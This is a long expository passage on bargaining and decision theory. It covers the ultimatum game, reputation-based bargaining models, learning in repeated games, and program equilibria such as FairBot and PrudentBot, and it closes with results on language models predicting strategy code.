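Researchers were responsible for the poor offers in all these experiments, since they programmed the computer and restricted the Proposers' choices. But they did not stand to gain from an acceptance, and a refusal would not have led them to make a better offer. So if the subjects were reasoning about rocks, they treated an offer as a rock even though someone had put it there.

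On his Arbital page about the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky counts the restricted offers in favour of LDT. An LDT Responder has a reason to accept them, because his policy can't raise an offer that is already as high as the rules allow. Yudkowsky concludes that subjects behave "suggestively like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them". He suggests that people may have a good sense of the mix of agents they usually meet, or that evolution gave them instincts resembling an LDT equilibrium.

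Economists had already proposed explanations without LDT. In models of reciprocity, people care about the motives behind an offer as well as the money. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, supposes that people become angry with anyone who turns out to lack even minimal altruism. They have no such reason to be angry about a computer's random draw, or about a small offer from someone who could not make a larger one.

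These models explain refusal by what the Responder wants. If he is angry and gets more satisfaction from punishing a stingy Proposer than from having $1, refusing is the better act at the moment he does it, so even a CDT agent with those preferences would refuse. LDT instead explains refusal by how the Responder chooses. He wants only the money, and he refuses because of the effect his policy has on offers. Blount's and Falk's comparisons both show that the source of an offer matters, but either explanation would predict that.

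The explanations give different answers in some other cases. Suppose a Proposer sincerely believes that she deserves $6 and offers $4. Someone who reacts to intentions has little reason to punish her, but under the acceptance rule a Responder still refuses 17% of the time. Or suppose a selfish Proposer has sealed her offer without considering how anyone would respond. Her selfishness might well provoke anger, but her offer does not depend on the Responder's policy, so an LDT agent that knew this would accept.

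Halevy and Peters (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested three families of economic models by setting a minimum on what Proposers could offer.

- If Responders care only about how the money is divided, Proposers who would have offered less than the minimum should now offer exactly the minimum. The other offers, and the chance that Responders accept an offer of a given size, should stay the same.
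- If Responders care about intentions, any given offer should seem no kinder than before and perhaps less kind, because the Proposer can no longer choose the stingiest options. Acceptance rates should fall or stay the same, and offers should rise or stay the same.
- If Responders care about what sort of person the Proposer is, and dislike making deals with people who are mainly after money, a minimum can lead to *lower* offers and *higher* acceptance rates.

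The results fitted the third family. Halevy and Peters also considered whether subjects had just treated the minimum as a hint about what to offer. If so, a minimum very close to zero should have produced even more low offers, and Responders should have accepted them even more often. The opposite happened in a further round of the experiment, as the third model had predicted.

This result does not fit easily with the acceptance rule as a description of human behaviour. Under the rule, the chance that the Responder accepts $3 depends only on what the Proposer would keep and what the Responder considers fair. A minimum of, say, $1 doesn't change what the Proposer would keep from a $3 offer, so it should change acceptance rates only if it changes what people consider fair.

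Halevy and Peters do not commit to one psychological account of the third model, but one possibility they mention is that people bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary bargaining, where someone who rejects a poor offer can usually make a counteroffer. How well a counteroffer works depends on things the Responder cannot see, such as how impatient the Proposer is. A subject with this habit would refuse a stranger's $1 even when refusing ends the game, without considering whether the stranger had predicted the refusal.

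## When the agent does not know whether the opponent is fixed or strategic

Someone who receives a single offer has little chance to find out whether the opponent who made it is fixed or strategic. If bargaining goes on for a while, he can learn something from how long the other side holds out, but a strategic opponent may hold out to look fixed.

### Types and imitation

Game theorists usually represent this uncertainty with a method John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. Each player has a *type*, which covers what the player wants and believes. Types are drawn at random before play begins, each player learns only their own, and everyone knows the probability of each type. An agent that may be facing a fixed opponent is playing a larger game in which, say, 5% of opponents always demand $9 and the other 95% are ordinary bargainers.

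In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used types to explain why building a reputation for toughness can be worthwhile. In one example, a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and the store can respond by sharing the market or by starting a price war that costs it more than sharing. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. Rivals can foresee this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so if everyone knows the store's payoffs, it never starts a price war.

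Now suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the store always fights. A store that would rather share has a reason to fight the early rivals, because sharing even once would show all the rivals that it does not always fight. The early rivals expect this and stay away.

The same thing can happen with a demand for $9. If 5% of bargainers are stubborn and nobody else ever demands $9, anyone who makes that demand must be stubborn, and the agent should take its dollar. But then the ordinary bargainers would gain by demanding $9 too. If half of them do, the chance that someone demanding $9 is stubborn falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or about 9.5%. If all of them do, the chance is 5%, and the agent learns nothing from the demand.

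### Abreu and Gul's model of bargaining

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, work out what happens when both sides can imitate stubborn types. Their model has three stages:

1. Chance makes each player stubborn with some small probability *z*. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. A rational player wants as much as possible as soon as possible, and money loses value for him at a rate *r* per day.
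2. One player names a demand. The other either accepts it or names a demand of his own that is incompatible with it. A rational player chooses which stubborn type to imitate.
3. Each player waits for the other to give in. Whoever gives in gets only what the other's demand leaves him.

The third stage is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both sides lose by waiting and each hopes to outlast the other. A rational player who has demanded $9 can come down to $6, but then he shows that he isn't stubborn, while the other player still might be. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that a player in this position gives in almost at once if offers follow each other quickly, so coming down is nearly as bad as conceding. Abreu and Gul prove that their result does not depend on who makes offers when, as long as both players can make them often.

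In equilibrium, each rational player concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If player 1 conceded any faster, player 2 would prefer to wait. If player 1 conceded any more slowly, player 2 would give up at once. With demands *d*₁ and *d*₂ written as shares of the total, player 1's rate is

```
λ₁ = r₂ × (1 − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂ − 1)
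```

The top line is what player 2 loses per day by postponing the share he could have now. The bottom line is how much more he gets if player 1 concedes first.

Only rational players ever concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely he is to be stubborn, until eventually it is certain. Both players reach this point at the same time. If player 1 reached it first, a rational player 2 would see that waiting was hopeless and concede immediately. But a rational player 1 would have expected that and would not have conceded just beforehand.

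### When both sides demand 90%

Suppose that each player has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type who demands $9 of the $10, and that money loses 10% of its value per day. Each player then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1/0.8, or 1.25% per day. Waiting one more day costs a player about 10 cents of the dollar he could get now by conceding, but it also gives him a 1.25% chance of gaining another $8, which is worth 10 cents.

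A rational player is indifferent between conceding at once and waiting, so he can expect no more than the $1 he would get by conceding at once. In Abreu and Gul's general formula for the symmetric case, each rational player gets 1 − *d* and the total loss is more than 2*d* − 1. If *d* is 90%, each rational player gets 10% and more than 80% is lost.

The timing leads to the same answer. The two concede at a combined rate of 2.5% per day, so they wait about 40 days on average. Money that arrives at such a random time is worth 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1), or 20%, of its face value, which leaves about $2 for the two of them. Nearly all of the loss comes from delay, because they fail to reach an agreement only if both are stubborn, which happens one time in 10,000.

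An opponent who has held out for 100 days has only a 3.5% probability of being stubborn. That probability rises to 12% after 200 days, 43% after 300 days and 100% after about 368 days. The agent eventually finds out whether it is facing a rock, but by then the money is worth almost nothing.

This result depends on the two sides being evenly matched. If they aren't, the weaker player concedes at the start with a probability just large enough that both players' probabilities of being rational reach zero at the same time. The table applies Abreu and Gul's formulas to other cases, assuming the players are equally patient.

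| Player 1's demand and chance of being stubborn | Player 2's demand and chance of being stubborn | Chance that player 2 concedes at once | Rational player 1 expects | Rational player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9, 1% | $9, 1% | 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $9, 4% | $9, 1% | 75% | $7.00 | $1.00 |
| $8.90, 1% | $9, 1% | 34% | $3.70 | $1.10 |
| $6, 1% | $9, 1% | 97% | $5.84 | $4.00 |

A player gains a great deal from being slightly more likely to be stubborn, and also gains from asking for less. Suppose one player demands $6 of $10 and the other demands $9. The second player can get $4 by giving in, so he loses more by waiting than he would if the first had demanded more, and he nearly always gives in.

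For this reason, Abreu and Gul find that delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided there are stubborn types for a wide enough range of demands. Rational players then make almost compatible demands and share the money in inverse proportion to their impatience, so equally patient players get about half each. Even when stubborn types make only a few different demands, delay disappears in the limit except in special cases, such as the symmetric case. But it can disappear slowly. With demands of $8.90 and $9, player 2 still holds out at first 28% of the time when only one player in a million is stubborn.

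Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. Subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts. But some subjects seemed to be a type the model leaves out, who conceded to a stubborn opponent in their opening demands.

### Using delay instead of refusal

Abreu and Gul's rational players, unlike LDT agents, each take the other's strategy as given. Neither can safely ask for $5, because the other would do better to keep demanding $9 and wait. Two copies of one LDT agent that recognise each other can still split the money evenly on the first day.

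An LDT agent still has to discourage other opponents from imitating the rock. When one refusal ended the game, it did this by refusing some $9 demands at random. If the rock's dollar stays available after a refusal, the agent can make the opponent wait instead. If money loses 10% of its value per day, $9 received after six days is worth less than $5 today, so a responsive opponent who foresees that the agent will concede only after six days has a reason to split evenly at once.

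Against a natural rock, this agent gets a dollar that is worth about 55 cents by the time it arrives. It averaged almost exactly that by refusing at random, so delay has no advantage if both sides are equally impatient. But if the opponent's money loses value twice as fast as the agent's, a three-day delay is enough, and the agent's dollar is still worth about 74 cents. An agent that is more patient than its opponent should therefore prefer delay to random refusal, but it has to keep to its policy even though by the second day it would rather have the dollar.

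### Learning from repeated play

These calculations assume the agent knows how common each type is. If it plays the same opponent repeatedly, it may be able to start with rough beliefs about his strategy and correct them as it goes.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work in a game that repeats forever. Suppose each player starts by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Kalai and Lehrer called this a *grain of truth*. If each player also updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and always plays a best response to them, the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

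The condition is hard to meet because the other players are learning too, so the agent has to give some probability to strategies that are best responses to beliefs about the agent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its example starts with the strategies "cooperate until round *t*, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever", one for each *t*, along with the version that never defects first. Whatever an agent believes about which of these it faces, its best response is also on the list, so two such agents each have a grain of truth. If one adds tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best responses are no longer on the list.

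John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that much larger classes of strategies run into trouble. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as a conflict between four requirements:

- Each player learns to predict what the others will do.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
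- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one whose every action the randomising strategy plays with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

No class satisfies all four in games that meet two conditions. The first is that no action is always at least as good as the others. The second is that a player who must commit to a single action can guarantee himself less than he would get by replying to the worst the others could do. Matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, meets both conditions. The demand game does not meet the second, at least as Wyeth and colleagues state the conditions. If demands run from $1 to $9, a player can guarantee himself $1 by demanding it, and $1 is also the most he can get against an opponent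 who demands $9.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The programs can consult the oracle too, so it has to answer questions about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

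A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. No fixed answer would be right. But the definition lets the oracle answer at random when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly *p*, here 1/2. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

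Consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. An agent that spreads its beliefs over this whole class can find its best response with the help of the oracle:

1. For two possible actions, it works out how much better one is than the other given its beliefs.
2. It describes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half if the first action is better, and below one half if the second is.
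3. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and acts on the answer.

The agent's own strategy therefore belongs to the class it has beliefs about, so agents of this kind can give each other a grain of truth. When two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer decides between them, so players who only want the best response can end up randomising in matching pennies. This randomisation is also why Nachbar's result does not apply to the class, since some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart of the kind he requires.

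Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that it neither fully formulated nor proved the case Kalai and Lehrer had in mind. They prove that case for repeated games that the players know. They also show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed.

If the agents don't know which game they are playing, ordinary Bayesian learning can fail. An agent may start out believing that any departure from its habits will probably lead to zero reward forever. It then never experiments, so it never learns that this belief is false. Both papers use *Thompson sampling* to avoid this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this are eventually very likely to be playing nearly best responses.

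An algorithm exists whose answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but nobody running it can tell when its answers have become accurate. A more serious problem is that all the players must share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

Even if we grant the oracle, the agents may not learn what an LDT agent needs to know. Leike and colleagues point out that these agents generally do not learn what would have happened in situations they never reach. An agent that has settled into taking $1 each round may never discover whether refusing ten times in a row would have lowered the demand.

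Reaching an equilibrium is also a weak kind of success. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson-sampling agents need not learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is an equilibrium too. A permanent split of $9 and $1 is likewise an equilibrium in the demand game.

The mathematics also separates the agent from its opponent in a way that LDT does not. Given what has happened so far, the players choose their actions independently, and each player's environment stays the same whatever strategy that player adopts. The agent can learn that refusing today changes tomorrow's demand, but it cannot represent an opponent who responds directly to its policy, or a copy whose next move must match its own.

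Wyeth and colleagues come closer to this in their work on *Self-AIXI*, an idealised agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. It predicts its later actions in the same way that it predicts everything else, instead of planning them, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual policy is among those it considers possible for itself. They remark that one published formula for this agent omits the update on the action it is considering and, taken literally, would turn it from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of one-step causal one.

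### Learners whose policy affects the environment

Real learning programs have no oracle. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what ordinary ones do when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their actions. In its example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and nobody else knows which day it is, careful driving will probably look better. But once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may exploit this by cutting them off, which the trial could not have revealed.

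Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the agent takes is a best action given that it has that policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the probability with which the agent will take one box. One-boxing pays 10 if the predictor has filled the opaque box and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. An agent that always takes one box gets 10. But whatever the agent's current policy, two-boxing pays 5 more on average, and a learner that tries both actions will notice. The only ratifiable policy, and the only one the learner can settle on, is to take both boxes, which pays 5.

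The theorem has a similar consequence for an agent that can't tell natural rocks from designed ones. A value-based learner that keeps meeting rocks and trying both responses will end up conceding to all of them, and responsive opponents who notice will leave more rocks. The learner then gets $1 from everyone, even if enough of them are responsive that refusing at random would earn more. This happens even though its estimates are correct, because it compares individual actions rather than policies.

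Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts where a man will be tomorrow and goes there, so the man's only ratifiable policy is to choose between two cities with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this, and keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a broad class of learners almost surely fails to converge, because the closer they get to the only ratifiable policy, the more their experience drives them away from it.

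Some of their experiments were more encouraging. In a version of Death in Damascus where one city is less dangerous, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found the best policy. But the learners kept cycling between moves in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does and a loss counts ten times as much as a win. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never converge in this game, but could not prove it.

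A learner can avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners usually converge on the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. In the rock example, the learner would concede to every rock for a long period, then refuse nearly half of them for another, and compare its average earnings. If the responsive opponents adjusted to each policy while the learner was trying it, the learner would discover that refusing earns more. If they judged the learner only by its long-run reputation, it would have to keep refusing, and losing money, until they noticed.

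## Opponents whose programs can be read

Repeated play shows an agent only how its opponent has acted so far. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Neither player has to guess whether the other is fixed or responsive, because the code determines how each program responds to every other. The code does not show why somebody wrote it, though, and that reason still matters in the demand game.

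### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from an observation of von Neumann's that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He calls a combination of programs a *program equilibrium* if no player could gain by replacing only his own program. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposes that both players submit this program:

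```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to switch, and both cooperate in a game they play only once.

Two economists had described programs like this in the 1980s, and later writers call them CliqueBots. They compare text, so an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if people in two communities write slightly different CliqueBots, the two versions defect against each other.

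### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare behaviour instead of text. Their *modal agents* act on what they can prove about how the opponent treats them, and how it treats certain simpler modal agents. The main examples are:

- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **DefectBot** always defects.
- **FairBot** cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.
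- **PrudentBot** cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

If these systems prove only true statements, FairBot and PrudentBot are *unexploitable*, meaning they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

It is less obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show that the two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

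1. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B. So if B is provable, A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
2. Suppose that PA proves "A and B". Then it proves A and it proves B, so by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. Löb's theorem applies to any statement of this form, so PA proves "A and B".
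5. Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates.

The same argument does not establish mutual defection, because a FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof. In Benson-Tilsen's example, Löb's theorem led an agent to take 5 when it could have had 10, but here it leads both programs to a better result than they would get by defecting.

These steps do not require the two programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, or search for proofs in different formal systems that share enough common ground.

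### How PrudentBot identifies a passive cooperator

The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot because it also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails this check and PrudentBot defects. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate with each other by an argument like the one above.

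PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA for the second check. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that it has no such proof, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA could do this only if it were inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives as a special case of Löb's theorem. PrudentBot therefore uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

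A modal agent cannot tell the two kinds of cooperator apart just by checking how they treat it. Suppose PA proves that an agent X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that too. So FairBot provably cooperates with X, just as CooperateBot does. If X checks nothing else, it must treat both the same way.

In the terms used for the demand game, CooperateBot is a rock and FairBot is a responsive opponent. They make the same move against X and differ only in what they would do against a program that defects.

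Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect his friends. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital, but it didn't, so one could say it cooperated with him. Nobody thinks he should go out and spread the virus in return. They add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

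### Why no modal agent is best against every opponent

PrudentBot gets the highest payoff, or ties for it, in every column of the table. No program can do this against every possible opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

That opponent has to recognise X's text, which a modal agent cannot do. But Barasz and colleagues find obstacles even when all the programs are modal agents:

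- **Perverse opponents.** If two modal agents ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1.
- **Hidden weaknesses.** JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognises FairBot's text and cooperates with nothing else can exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do so, because JustBot's behaviour is the same as FairBot's. A contest among modal agents would therefore never expose the flaw.
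- **Limited foresight.** WaitFairBots resemble FairBot but rely on stronger axioms, and there is one for every level of strength. According to Barasz and colleagues, who leave out the proof, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to establish mutual cooperation with all WaitFairBots above some level.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" leaves open whether there is a useful definition of the "best" modal agent, but doesn't offer one. It suggests that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since one is unlikely to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot that arose naturally.

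This reply works less well against King's proof that every agent does worse than some other agent at something. Someone would have to write an odd program like TrollBot on purpose, but King's proof uses only a rock and an opponent of the agent's own kind.

### Programs with a limited search

FairBot, as defined above, has to determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program can always do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to a FairBot that stops after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, but defect if it is too small for any useful proof.

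Critch, Dennis and Russell put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022). After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect. Most reasoned that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The actual proof that the programs cooperate avoids this regress with a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate".

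Critch and colleagues compare this program with three others. The last column gives the result when *k* is large.

| Program | Rule | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC (the limited FairBot) | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
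| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

CUPOD cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. DUPOC defects by default, yet two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, while two CUPODs both defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to open their rules to inspection should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will, because a policy of cooperating until they foresee a defection may lead both sides to defect as soon as they understand each other.

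DUPOC also defects against a program that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for it to analyse. Critch and colleagues list this as one of DUPOC's advantages, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check. In the comments on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, one reader doubts that any interesting agent would be provably cooperative to an opponent no more complex than itself. Another replies that two FairBots are provably cooperative to each other even when one has much more computing power.

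Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But the symmetry might fail inside the proof checker, where "cooperate" and "defect" are different symbols and proofs about them could differ in length.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, remove this difficulty by building a proof system in which swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. In this system, the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates. They checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

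They also corrected one of the exercises that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy, which asks what DIMCID does against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects, although the published answer was that both cooperate. Suppose there were a proof that DIMCID defects. The statement "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" would then follow, because its first part would be false, and DIMCID defects if it can prove that statement. So a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. DIMCID therefore defects because of a spurious proof, like the one that misled Benson-Tilsen's agent.

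### Simulating the opponent

Even with plenty of time, a program may be unable to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) developed an alternative that only has to run the opponent. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would respond to it and copies that response.

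When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another. If ε is 1%, the chain is about 100 programs long on average, and it ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies it, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates only 1% of the time, so DefectBot averages 1.02, much less than the 2 its designer could have got by submitting a program that cooperates.

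*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, which CliqueBots would require.

With three players, each program that simulates both others starts nearly two new simulations, so the simulations multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence that all the programs can see. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels of simulation to run, then gives the programs it simulates a shortened sequence so that they run fewer. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game in which they can respond at each level to what happened at earlier levels. With shared randomness, such programs can reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than the others could limit that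 player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without it, programs that work by simulation cannot reach some of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

In practice, an agent may know much less about its opponent than its full code. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. Suppose each player could switch to a program that makes any move he likes, without changing the information the other program receives. They prove that the possible equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game, at least when neither player chooses his program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing an opponent's program has the same weakness if the program can recognise the test, because it can cooperate in the test and defect in the actual game.

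### Causal decision theorists can submit these programs too

FairBots cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, as copies of an LDT agent do. But in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that an agent doesn't need LDT to benefit from such programs. A CDT agent that can choose only between cooperating and defecting will defect. If it can instead submit a program that the other program will read, its choice causally affects how the other program acts. Against a CliqueBot, submitting an identical CliqueBot gets the CDT agent a payoff of 2 and any other program gets it at most 1, so it submits the CliqueBot.

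FairBot follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on payoffs, so it isn't an LDT agent either. Its success therefore doesn't prove that LDT agents would cooperate with each other.

CDT and LDT recommend different programs if the other player acts on a prediction of which program the agent will submit. Suppose the other player has already submitted CooperateBot if he predicted that the agent would submit CooperateBot, and DefectBot otherwise. A CDT agent treats the other player's program as settled and submits DefectBot, while an LDT agent submits CooperateBot. If the other player predicted correctly, the CDT agent gets 1 and the LDT agent gets 2. DiGiovanni accepts that such cases are possible but thinks people have overstated how often they occur.

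### Why readable code leaves the split open

DiGiovanni also distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the players agree on which outcome they want, and each needs only an assurance that the others will do their part. A program that cooperates on condition that the others do can provide that assurance. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better for everyone than no deal, but the players disagree about which to choose.

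Tennenholtz's main theorem shows how little readable code does to settle such a disagreement. Some program equilibrium produces any payoffs that the players could get by playing the game in some way, provided each gets at least as much as he could secure if everyone else tried to hold him down. In the demand game, a player who demands $10 holds the other to nothing, so every possible division qualifies. For instance, both players could submit this program:

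```
if other_program == my_program:
    demand 9 if I am player 1, or 1 if I am player 2
else:
    demand 10
```

Player 2 gets $1 by submitting this program and nothing by submitting any other. The same argument works if the program gives each player $5, or gives player 2 the $9. It even works if each player demands $2 and $6 goes to waste. Demanding $2 each is not an equilibrium of the ordinary demand game, because either player could safely ask for more, but here a player who submitted a program that asked for more would get nothing.

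The theorem also allows unequal results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one program equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates while player 2 cooperates 60% of the time. Their average payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4, both higher than they would get by defecting. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, but equal cooperation is such an obvious target that designers who have never met are likely to aim for it.

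Proof-based programs can cooperate when their code is worded differently, but not when their designers want different things. Suppose one program demands $5 if it can prove that the other demands $5 or less, and otherwise demands $10. Two such programs would split the money evenly, by the same reasoning as for two FairBots. Now suppose another designer thinks he deserves $6, so his program demands $6 if it can prove that the other demands $4 or less, and otherwise demands $10. The first program never demands less than $5, so the second demands $10. The first then demands $10 too, and both get nothing. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games only turn those games into coordination or bargaining games, without resolving the conflict.

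A designer may also decide not to read the other program. If he expects his opponent to submit a program that works out his demand and gives the best reply, he can submit "return 9" and collect $9. The opponent's program gains nothing by simulating his, since this only confirms that the best reply is $1. If both designers submit "return 9", both get nothing.

An opponent's program could discourage this by applying the acceptance rule to "return 9". But the code "return 9" does not show whether its designer considered how other programs would respond, so the opponent may be refusing a natural rock, which refusals cannot discourage.

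### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can estimate what a program will do without proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them to approximately interpret an opponent's code, as a practical way to reach something like program equilibrium.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well twelve models understood 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran the strategies to find the right answers. To check that the models weren't relying on familiar names and comments, they repeated the test with comments deleted and class names replaced, and again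 with every name scrambled. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

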